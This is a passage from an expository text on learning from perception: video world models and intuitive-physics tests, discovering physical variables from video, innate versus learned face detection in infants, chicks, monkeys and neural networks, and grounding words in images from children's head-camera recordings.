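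Any such test also needs an untrained network for comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to people's emotions. Le and colleagues made this comparison, and the gap between 67.0% without training and 81.7% with it is the best reason to think their unit learned something.

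We would learn much less about a network from failing to find a face neuron than from finding one. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 language models needed per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If image networks work similarly, the information that a picture shows a face could be spread over many units, and a linear probe could still find it because it combines all of them.

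## Learning objects, depth and physics from video

A photograph of a person on a sofa contains little information about which parts would move if the person stood up. A video often shows this directly, because the parts of an object usually move together. Video also contains evidence about how far away things are and what happens to them while they are out of sight.

### What motion adds

Here is one row of a picture at two successive moments:

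5 2 8 1 9 3 7 4
5 2 6 8 1 9 7 4

Comparing the two rows suggests a boundary that isn't obvious in either row alone, because 8 1 9 has moved one place to the right together while 5, 2, 7 and 4 have stayed still. The move uncovered a 6 and hid the 3. If the group keeps moving at the same speed, the 3 will reappear in the fifth row. A network that has kept the 3 among its internal numbers can predict this easily. Training by prediction therefore rewards keeping track of hidden things, provided the network's memory reaches back far enough.

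A moving camera provides evidence of depth. If the camera slides sideways by a distance b, a point at distance Z shifts across the picture by fb/Z pixels, where f is a constant of the lens. With f = 500 and a slide of 10 centimetres, a cup one metre away shifts by 50 pixels and a tree ten metres away by 5. From these shifts, a learner can infer that the tree is ten times as far away as the cup, but not that the cup is one metre away, because a scene twice as large, filmed by a camera that moved twice as far, would produce the same pictures.

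Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used such regularities to find objects without labels. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. The network receives one full frame and a random 10% of the patches from a frame a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the later frame. The full frame already shows what everything looks like, so the extra patches mostly provide information about movement.

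To outline an object, the researchers shift one small patch of it and have the network predict the rest of the picture. If the patch belongs to a cup, the cup moves in the prediction and the table stays put. Comparing this prediction with one made without the shift gives the cup's outline. The outlines were about as good as those from several systems trained on human annotations, though slightly worse than those from SAM2, a leading system of that kind. To estimate depth, the researchers gave the network two side-by-side views of a scene, and it identified the more distant of two points more than 90% of the time. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

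The researchers already thought of an object as something whose parts move together, and they built this human knowledge into the procedure for reading out the answers. The outlines also have no category labels, so the method separates a cup from a table but doesn't group it with other cups.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Aw and colleagues' network predicts pixels, and its predictions blur when the future is uncertain. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 100, a value that never occurs.

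V-JEPA, a family of video networks from Meta, avoids this by predicting representations, which can leave out unpredictable details. During training, a program hides large blocks of a clip of up to three seconds, usually in the same place in every frame. An encoder f turns the visible part into internal numbers, and a predictor p uses them to estimate the internal numbers for the hidden part. A second encoder g, like the teacher in DINO, processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answer. The penalty is

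L = ‖p(f(visible part)) − g(hidden part)‖₁

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. V-JEPA learns passively, from videos that other people filmed, although developers have since adapted its successor, V-JEPA 2, to plan robot movements.

### The surprise test

Developmental psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, and measure which they look at longer. Researchers have adapted this method for video networks. In one clip, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. In the other, it never reappears. The network predicts the frames after time t from those before it, and the researchers record the error:

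Sₜ = ‖p(f(frames before t)) − g(frames after t)‖₁

This error, called "surprise", is averaged over each clip. The network passes if the impossible clip has the higher average, so guessing would score 50%.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA three sets of such pairs.

| Test | Videos | Examples of what it tests | V-JEPA |
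|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Simulated | Objects don't vanish, jump or change shape | 98% |
| GRASP | Simulated | Gravity, support, collisions | 66% |
| InfLevel | Real objects | Solidity, gravity, hidden objects | 62% |

VideoMAEv2, a similar network that predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about videos in words. On a larger, private set of IntPhys pairs, the biggest V-JEPA network made errors on fewer than 0.3%, while people had made errors on 12% to 30%. When judging each clip alone, the network was only slightly better than people.

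V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects. A smaller version did no better than untrained networks on collisions and solidity. Two of the InfLevel tasks were not a fair test of V-JEPA, because they depended on an event too early for the network's memory, such as a demonstration that a cup had no bottom. The headline scores are upper limits, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best result for each property. Using one fixed number lowered V-JEPA's scores only a little.

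The researchers then trained V-JEPA on different sets of videos. With 128 hours of tutorial videos, repeated many times, it still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. When trained on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, it scored near chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can acquire such expectations through a general learning method, without built-in knowledge of objects.

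### Harder scenes and a child's view

Four months later, several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses realistic scenes with moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either bounces off course or carries straight on. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it, so the ball's movement alone doesn't show whether a video is physically possible.

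The V-JEPA network that had scored 98.3% on the original test scored 53.8% on this one. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, and people scored 96.4%. Limited memory is one likely reason for the models' low scores, since V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Realistic scenes also contain many other sources of prediction error, such as shadows and camera movement, which can obscure the effect of one impossible event.

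In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training videos were the problem. They trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from head cameras worn by three small children, and tested it on IntPhys 2.

| Network | Training videos | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's recordings | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
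| VideoMAE | Children's recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |

Su and colleagues concluded that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. They suggested that children also learn by relating what they see to their own movements, which the recordings leave out.

The scores only weakly support that suggestion. All four networks scored close to chance, so the test could hardly have revealed a benefit from better videos. No network in the comparison received information about movement. Training length also differed greatly. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) calculates from the released SAYCam network that it had processed about 467,000 clips, compared with 276 million for a large V-JEPA network. The SAYCam network may therefore have learned too little from its recordings to be a fair test of what they contain. Longer training alone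 is unlikely to be enough, though, since the network trained on 128 hours of tutorials had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video and scored only 54%.

### What prediction error measures

A network can pass the surprise test for the wrong reason if its error is higher somewhere unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai therefore marked the patches and moments in which each violation was visible and measured the error only there. On one test of whether objects move continuously, the SAYCam network scored about 80% by the usual method, which averages error over the whole picture, and 54% by theirs. A large V-JEPA network improved from about 68% to 73%, because averaging can also hide a correct response. For a network they had trained on another set of children's recordings, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs.

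Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated what is possible from how things move. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. These were V-JEPA 2's average errors:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
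| Platform below | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening below | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The error depended on whether the ball stopped, regardless of what was underneath it. A test with only the opening would have suggested that the network had learned about support, while one with only the platform would have suggested that it predicted balls would pass through solid surfaces. This may be because the predictor mostly continues the movement in its input and makes little use of the platform.

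Hristov and colleagues also made clips that repeated a single frame. These clips usually produced a higher prediction error than the original videos, even though a still picture should be easy to predict. On IntPhys 2, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's representation distinguished possible from impossible events with 58% accuracy, compared with 49% for VideoMAEv2. V-JEPA 2's representation therefore contains a little information about physical possibility, but its prediction error is an unreliable measure of it.

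### Video generators and sound

Video generators have to output every pixel, so their mistakes are visible. *Physion-Eval* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used five leading generators to recreate physical processes from real videos. Expert viewers found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person videos. *Principia* (2026) tested whether generated videos keep the relations that physical laws require, such as that two balls dropped together should land together. The generators produced realistic textures but failed to keep such relations, and models that answer questions about videos were no better at detecting the failures.

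The networks inside these generators contain more information about physics than their videos suggest. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three generators that gradually turn random noise into a video. They ran this process backwards from test clips and trained linear probes on the networks' internal numbers at each step. On IntPhys and InfLevel, a probe on the best generator labelled single clips as possible or impossible with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video the generators take as input scored 50%, so the information had to come from the generators' own computation. On IntPhys 2, accuracy was between 55% and 68%.

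These probes were trained on clips labelled possible or impossible, whereas the surprise test uses no labels for training, so the 81% is not comparable with V-JEPA's 98% on pairs. The faulty videos also suggest that the generators make limited use of the information the probes found.

Sound can reveal events that are out of sight. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict representations of sight and sound, and built a physics test that requires combining the two. On the part of the test that needs no worked examples, their network averaged 65.5% and Google's Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3%. People scored between 84% and 99%, depending on the task.

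### Counting hidden variables

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues at Columbia University (2021) tried to identify, from video alone, the quantities that determine a pendulum's motion. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, but two variables, the pendulum's angle and how fast the angle is changing, fully describe its swing. A single frame does not show the speed, so they trained a network to take two consecutive frames and predict the next two.

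In between, the network compresses the frames into a much shorter list of numbers. As the pendulum moves, this list traces out a surface, and the number of dimensions of that surface is the number of variables needed. To estimate it, a program counts how many recorded points lie within a small distance r of a given point. On a line, doubling r doubles the count, and on a flat surface it multiplies the count by four. In general,

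d ≈ log₂(points within 2r / points within r)

so a 26-fold increase would mean 4.7 dimensions. The algorithm that the team used combines many such comparisons.

A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four variables: two angles and two speeds. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program estimated 4.7 from video. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs. This gave the correct answer, but the rounding relied on physics that the program had not discovered. For videos without a known answer, it found 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable dancing figure and 24 for a fire.

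Rounding makes the estimates look more reliable than they are. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports that the Columbia method gave an estimate of 4.46 variables for an elastic pendulum that has six, which would round to four. A newer method gave 6.00.

Once the team knew how many variables were needed, they trained a second network to compress the list to exactly that many. The double pendulum's four variables were enough to predict later frames. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not identify the others, even after comparing them with speeds, energies and combinations of these. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

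We should expect this, because if x and y describe a pendulum completely, so do x + y and x − y, since anyone can calculate either pair from the other. Training a network to predict accurately therefore doesn't favour the pair that physicists use. Another network, given labels for 30% of the data, still partly recovered the familiar quantities, estimating the arms' angles from the four variables with errors of about 10 degrees. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) shows that an additional inductive bias, requiring the variables to change smoothly, makes them much better organised.

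### The third frame of a falling apple

The LessWrong debate about unknown file formats began with a much stronger claim about learning physics from video. In a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence watching a webcam. It would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory might rank below Newton's, but it would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

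titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, assumed that the superintelligence could decode the images and asked what it could infer from them. Two frames might be enough to reveal a solid object if the apple turned slightly between them. Patterns near the middle of the red area would shift more than those near its edges, while some disappeared on one side and new ones appeared on the other. A rotating ball would explain all of this.

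A third frame lets us calculate an acceleration. Suppose the apple has dropped 0, 5 and 20 pixels. It moved 5 pixels and then 15, so its speed rose by 10 pixels per frame. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so we need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. If it is, the apple should have dropped 45 pixels by then. After a few more successful predictions, further frames of the same fall add very little information.

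A constant downward acceleration is much less than Newton's law, which says that all masses attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. A video of two falling apples would therefore show them moving in parallel, with no visible attraction. To explain the fall by attraction, the superintelligence would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

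Evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to find. Astronomers found it in a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight near the sun during an eclipse. titotal also revealed that the apple and grass pictures in the post were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory. A reader added that the frames could come from an animation that followed no physics.

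The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that general relativity is simple. Its equations are short, as titotal accepts for the laws of physics in general, so a reasoner that favours short descriptions might give them a reasonable probability from the start. But a full description of the video also needs a planet, an apple, light, a lens and a sensor, together with the rules that connect them to the numbers in the file. Rival theories need a camera too, but a rule such as "red things speed up by 10 pixels per frame" works without a planet, so the planet adds length only to the description that uses general relativity.

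A few deep laws could together explain the apple's colour, the bend of the grass and the path of the light, while shortcuts need a separate rule for each. With a vast and varied collection of data, the deep laws might well give the shorter description. With only three frames, there is little description to shorten, and deriving the apple's redness from physics would require describing the chemistry of its skin, which is far longer than the colour value.

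Yudkowsky's claim also depends on what it means to consider a hypothesis. Let E stand for Einstein's theory and N for Newton's, each combined with the same account of the scene and the camera. By the rules of probability,

Pr(E | frames) / Pr(N | frames) = [Pr(frames | E) / Pr(frames | N)] × [Pr(E) / Pr(N)]

Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically identical pixels for a falling apple, so the first factor on the right is 1. A reasoner that considered Einstein's theory a thousand times less probable than Newton's before the video will still do so after three frames or three thousand. But the frames can make both theories more probable than one in which apples hover.

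An ideal reasoner that assigns a probability to every possible theory already has general relativity among its hypotheses before it sees the first frame. Yudkowsky is right in that sense, but the hypothesis doesn't come from watching the apple. As titotal rightly argues, the frames are not evidence for general relativity over simpler accounts of the fall.

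## How much must be built in: infants, animals and models trained on their experience

Every learner starts with assumptions, which come from evolution in newborn animals and from engineers in neural networks. For a category such as "face", the starting point could be a built-in concept that lets a newborn identify faces in varied views. It could also be a much weaker bias, such as a tendency to look at pale shapes with dark spots near the top. Some other objects, such as bowling balls, also fit that description, but an infant with this bias would look at faces often and so would have plenty of examples from which to learn the category.

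To find out which of these an animal or a program has, researchers need to know what it has already seen.

### Newborn babies and chicks

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe an experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. An experimenter held a white, head-shaped board in front of each baby and moved it slowly to one side. One board had the features of a face, one had the same features scrambled, and one was blank. The experimenter didn't know which board the baby was seeing, because only the backs were visible to the experimenter. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank board through 21.

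Most of this difference came from having any pattern at all, and only the last 8 degrees are evidence of something specific to faces. The preference also doesn't grow steadily with age. In a different test with still pictures, five-week-olds looked equally long at faces and scrambled faces, ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, and most nineteen-week-olds looked at it less than at the alternatives.

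Morton and Johnson explained this pattern with two mechanisms. The first, CONSPEC, contains some information about the structure of a face and turns the newborn towards anything that fits. The second, CONLERN, learns from experience what faces look like and begins to affect where the infant looks when it is about two months old. On this theory, the built-in part mainly selects training data for the part that learns.

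Researchers disagree about how much CONSPEC has to contain. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a review, describes evidence that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, whether or not the pattern resembles a face. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* adds that newborns also prefer outlines with more of the features in the wider part, a preference they showed with triangles and trapezoids. A face meets both conditions, so a newborn could prefer faces without any information specific to faces. The experiments in *Face preference at birth* gave some support to each side.

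Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, object that no single general preference is enough. Electrical recordings from newborns' brains show no general bias towards top-heavy patterns, and other properties, such as contrast and the shape of the head's outline, also matter. An explanation without a face template would therefore have to combine several biases. The more biases it needs, the less it differs from a rough template, which might be just three dark blobs in a triangle.

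Babies who are 37 minutes old have usually seen a few faces, so very fast learning could explain some of these results. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* mentions a report that even fetuses respond to face-like patterns, but other researchers have criticised that report's methods. Chicks allow a cleaner test, as *The Evolution of Social Orienting* points out, because researchers can keep them from seeing anything until the experiment begins. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2019) reports that such chicks prefer to approach a stuffed hen over a scrambled version of it. Kobylkov and Vallortigara recorded from neurons in young chicks that had never seen a face, and found that the neurons responded strongly to three dark features arranged like a face, but much less when the pattern was upside down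 or asymmetric.

### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

*Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) describes infant monkeys that were kept from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When they were then shown photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of either species apart. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they easily told apart faces of the species they had seen but had great difficulty with the other. The results suggest a broad initial sensitivity to faces that experience narrows.

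Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, came to a different conclusion. Staff wearing welders' masks raised three macaques by hand, played with them several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates. The researchers later scanned the monkeys' brains while showing them pictures. In normally raised monkeys, several small regions of the cortex, called face patches, respond more to faces than to other objects. The three monkeys deprived of faces had weak and inconsistent face patches or none at all. They had regions for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, so the deprivation had not damaged their vision in general.

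Arcaro and colleagues also showed the monkeys 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The normally raised monkeys had begun to favour faces well before they developed face patches.

Arcaro and colleagues suggest how looking at faces could produce the face patches. At birth, the visual cortex already contains maps of the retina, in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain. A monkey that looks straight at faces keeps placing them at the centre of its retina, so the part of the map for central vision becomes tuned to them. This explains why face patches appear in the same places in different animals, and it requires only the map, not a face template, to be present at birth. Pierce and Kuipers' program had to work out this kind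 of layout from its sensor readings. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, chemical gradients lay down such maps before birth, and waves of activity in the retina then refine them.

The two monkey studies conflict over whether monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer them. Arcaro and colleagues point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked at faces more often than at objects, but that the difference was not statistically significant. This weakens Sugita's evidence for a preference but doesn't rule one out. To avoid exposing their own monkeys to faces, Arcaro and colleagues showed them no pictures of faces before the age of 90 days, so they could have missed an earlier preference that had faded by then. Species may also matter. *Face processing in animal models* notes that Sugita used Japanese macaques, while Arcaro and colleagues used rhesus macaques. However, it also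 cites a study of three-week-old rhesus monkeys, raised without seeing faces, that supports an early, coarse representation of faces.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that an innate detector could lie below the cortex, in which case a missing face patch would not reveal whether the detector had survived. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) had considered the related objection that an innate preference might need experience of faces to survive. They argued that such a preference would be weak and difficult to distinguish from learning. The two sides hold similar views on the role of structures below the cortex. Livingstone (2018), a member of the team that raised the face-deprived monkeys, had already accepted that these structures may drive early looking at faces, and rejected only "an actual face template".

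*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that a region which responds to faces in sighted people also responded when people blind from birth touched 3D-printed faces. This suggests that the region can develop its response to faces without sight. It doesn't show whether a brain can recognise a kind of thing it has never encountered, because blind people can learn about faces by touch, starting with their own.

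### Networks that have never seen a face

No experiment on animals can remove the effects of evolution. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore deprived AlexNet, an image network, of faces. They used a face detector and two human checkers to remove pictures with faces from ImageNet, then trained the network with labels to sort the remaining 662,619 pictures into 736 categories.

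To test the network, Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on its internal numbers, using 70 pictures of faces and 70 of each of 204 other categories. The classifier correctly categorised 86.5% of new faces, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. With another classifier, the deprived network was slightly better than the ordinary one at telling 133 people apart (69.3% against 65.9%). Features learned from other objects were evidently enough to recognise faces once the researchers supplied labelled examples.

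The deprived network's features were less specialised, though. Each channel in a network applies one filter across the whole picture, and Xu and colleagues looked for the channels that responded most to faces. In the deprived network, these channels responded on average 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. Turning a face upside down reduced the response only in the ordinary network. That network had trained on about twice as many pictures, so the missing faces may not account for the whole difference.

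Some selectivity for faces appears without training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random parameters and examined the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. About 250 of them responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. Chance would produce at most about 43 at the threshold they used. The units also responded to new collections of faces. Training on pictures with most faces removed weakened this selectivity, and adding face pictures strengthened it. The monkeys' face patches depended on experience in a similar way.

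This makes the chick neurons harder to interpret. If random connections can produce units tuned to the layout of a face, such tuning doesn't prove that evolution selected a face detector. Baek and colleagues also found units tuned to 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and suggest that objects with simple, distinctive shapes are the most likely to have such units. But a newly hatched chick also approaches the hen. The face units in a random network have no special connection to any behaviour, and Baek and colleagues needed labelled pictures both to find them and to train a classifier that used them. A chick has no labels, so it must inherit a link between the neurons' response and the act of approaching.

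Xu and colleagues describe networks like theirs as free of inherited biases towards particular categories. But their network, AlexNet, is convolutional, so it has assumptions about pictures built in. Engineers kept convolutional designs because they worked well on photographs, many of which showed people. Choosing designs this way resembles natural selection, although nothing in the resulting design describes a face.

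### From moving objects to hands and gaze

Hands are harder to discover than faces because they are small and keep changing shape. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) proposed that infants might find them through a simple cue, the "mover" event, in which a moving region of the picture reaches a stationary one and causes it to move or change.

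Their program divides a video into cells of 30 by 30 pixels. Suppose that one cell shows a cup on a table. The program records a mover event if all of the following happen:

1. The cell stays stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell, and motion leaves it within a second.
3. The cell becomes stable again for at least two seconds.
4. It looks different from before.

A hand that takes the cup away meets these conditions, since the cell now shows only the table, but a person who walks past the table does not, because the cup is still there afterwards. The program can apply this rule without a description of hands, cups or people.

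The researchers compared this cue with several others by taking the 2,500 best candidates from each and counting how many were hands.

| Cue | Candidates that were hands |
|---|---|
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Visually striking regions | 0.5% |
| Features typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Any strong motion | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to general motion, because half of its candidates came from a video of people walking without touching any objects. The mover rule found no events in that video. Ignoring such motion is an advantage in practice, since infants also see many things move that are not hands.

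Ullman and colleagues used the 2,500 mover regions to train a hand detector. At first, 97% of the regions it marked were hands, but it found only 2% of all the hands in the test videos, mostly hands grasping something. To find more, the program followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, which gave it views of the hand in other positions. It also learned how hands connect to the face through the shoulders and arms. It could then learn new appearances from hands in familiar positions, and new positions from hands with a familiar appearance. After three rounds, the detector performed almost as well as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

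Infants also see their own hands, so the researchers filmed two adults' hands from near the adults' heads and trained a detector on those pictures. At a setting where it found 2% of freely moving hands, only about 15% of its detections were correct, compared with 97% for the mover version. It did even worse on other people's hands holding objects. Hands look different from the owner's viewpoint. Recordings from a real infant might be even less useful.

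The same events can teach a program where people are looking, because people usually look at an object as they reach for it. At the start of each mover event, the program stored a picture of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Ullman and colleagues trained it on videos of seven people moving objects on a table and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each person. It was almost as accurate as two human observers who saw the same pictures.

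The program had no labelled hands or gaze directions, but an existing face detector located the faces for the gaze experiment, and the method that linked hands to arms also started from the face. All the videos, about 65 minutes in total, came from stationary cameras. The study therefore shows how a program can use faces and movement to learn about hands and gaze, but it does not explain how the program could come to detect faces.

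It also shows how a weak bias differs from a built-in concept. About a third of the first 2,500 regions weren't hands, and the learning still worked because hands were the most common thing that fitted the rule. If something else fitted it more often, the system could learn that instead. Ullman and colleagues predict that if monkeys often watched a mechanical device moving objects, brain regions for hands might come to represent the device too. An animal born with a concept of a hand should not confuse the device with a hand.

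### Video from children's head cameras

A laboratory video of people moving objects on a table is much tidier than what a child sees. The most widely used recordings of children's experience are SAYCam, the head-camera videos used in the physics study by Su and colleagues. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three children wore the cameras for about two hours a week from the age of roughly 6 months to 32 months, for a total of 478 hours. One child, known as S, accounts for 221 of those hours. If S was awake for 12 hours a day, the camera recorded a little over 2% of S's waking life in that period. BabyView, a newer and larger project that is still under way, uses head cameras that also have sensors to record movement.

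Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, summarise what networks have learned from SAYCam recordings. In 2020, Orhan and colleagues found that visual categories emerged in a network trained without labels to identify which stretch of the recording a frame came from. Frames from one stretch often show the same room and people from different angles, so the network has to respond to what stays the same. The inductive bias is that things seen close together in time tend to belong together. The child's movement provides the different views of one thing that other methods create by cropping images and changing their colours.

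Most such networks process the recordings in shuffled order, some of them hundreds of times, whereas a child experiences each moment once, in order. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning*, Jiang and colleagues cite Bowers's objection that this difference undermines any conclusions about how children learn.

Training on video in the order it was recorded is difficult because successive frames are nearly identical, so each adds little, and because a network trained on an hour of kitchen video may overwrite what it learned from the garden. Yang and Ren reported in 2025 that a memory of earlier frames, much smaller than the whole recording, brought a purely visual network close to the results of shuffled training. Jiang and colleagues built on this method in BabyCL, a system they trained on the recordings of child S. It divides the video into events of about three minutes and stores some of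 them. Each training step then mixes recent and older material. The network learns to match altered copies of a frame, to identify which event a frame belongs to, and to match frames with what adults were saying.

Linear probes on the frozen networks gave these results:

| Training | 24 categories from the child's recordings | 100 ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| In order, no memory | 18.4% | 2.9% |
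| In order, with memory | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| BabyCL | 45.7% | 25.4% |
| Shuffled, 400 passes | 60.2% | 37.2% |

The other three trained networks in the table learned only by matching frames with speech, so BabyCL's advantage may come from its additional visual tasks as well as from how it organises its memory. "A single pass" describes the order in which the material arrives, but BabyCL revisits what it stores several times. Its visual memory can hold up to 60% of the video. When Jiang and colleagues cut this to 12%, accuracy at choosing the picture that matched a word fell from 45.0% to 38.5% (guessing would score 25%).

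Even the shuffled version performs far worse than networks trained on web images. The shortened run of DINOv3 described earlier scored 87.2% on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a harder test than choosing among 100. But DINOv3 is also a much larger network trained on vastly more pictures, so the gap can't be attributed to the child's video alone. ImageNet also favours networks trained on web photographs, because its own pictures come from the web. Aw and colleagues found that networks can learn other abilities well from children's camera video, such as outlining objects.

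A network trained on video from a child's head camera also benefits from the child's biases, even though they aren't built into the network. The camera points wherever the child turns, so a child who turns towards faces and busy hands fills the recording with them. According to *The visual experience dataset*, head cameras show that infants see more faces than hands in their first few months, and that the ratio reverses as they become toddlers. This is partly because adults lean over the cot, but the child's own looking may contribute too. SAYCam's recordings start at about six months, when the child has already spent months learning what to look at. Training an identical network on video from a camera fixed to the pram would help to show how much a network gains from the child's choices.

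## Learning which words go with which sights

SAYCam's cameras also recorded what adults were saying. Speech adds words, which silent video lacks, and shows how broadly or narrowly speakers group things. A single photograph of a child's uncle fits "person", "face" and "my uncle" equally well. A network trained only on images might have features for all three groupings, and for others without a common name, such as men photographed indoors. Other uses of the words distinguish them, because "person" also goes with people who have their backs to the camera, "face" with babies and drawings, and "my uncle" with just one man.

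A word can also group things that look quite different. A child has to learn that "dog" covers golden retrievers and Chihuahuas but not cows, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*.

### Contrastive training

The usual way to link images with words is contrastive training on image-text pairs. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector, and another, the text encoder, turns each piece of text into a vector of the same length. The dot product of the two vectors measures how similar they are.

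Training takes N pairs at a time and calculates the similarity of every image to every text. This gives a table with N rows and N columns, in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal. If vᵢ is the vector for image i and uⱼ the vector for text j, the penalty for the images is

L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ)]

The fraction is the probability that the system gives to the correct text for image i. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, set it to 0.07. A second penalty, L_text, is calculated the same way for each text across all the images, and the total penalty is the average of the two.

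Take two invented pairs from a child's recordings:

| | "look at the ball" | "there's the cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Frame showing a ball | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Frame showing a cat | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Dividing by 0.07 turns the first row into 5 and 3. The correct utterance gets a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³) = 0.88, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that, 0.13. The second row becomes 4 and 4, so the probability is 0.5 and the penalty 0.69. The average penalty for the images is 0.41. Each correct frame gets a probability of 0.73 within its column, for a penalty of 0.31. The overall penalty is the average of 0.41 and 0.31, which is 0.36.

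Training can lower this total by moving the cat frame closer to "there's the cat" and further from "look at the ball". If its similarities to the two phrases change to 0.42 and 0.14, the total falls to 0.06.

Nothing in the procedure marks "ball" as the important word. In the simplest text encoder, each word has one vector, and the vector for an utterance is their average. People say "look" and "the" with many different things in view, so moving those words' vectors towards pictures of balls would raise the penalty on other pairs. Moving the vector for "ball" in that direction raises it much less.

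### The ambiguity of pointing

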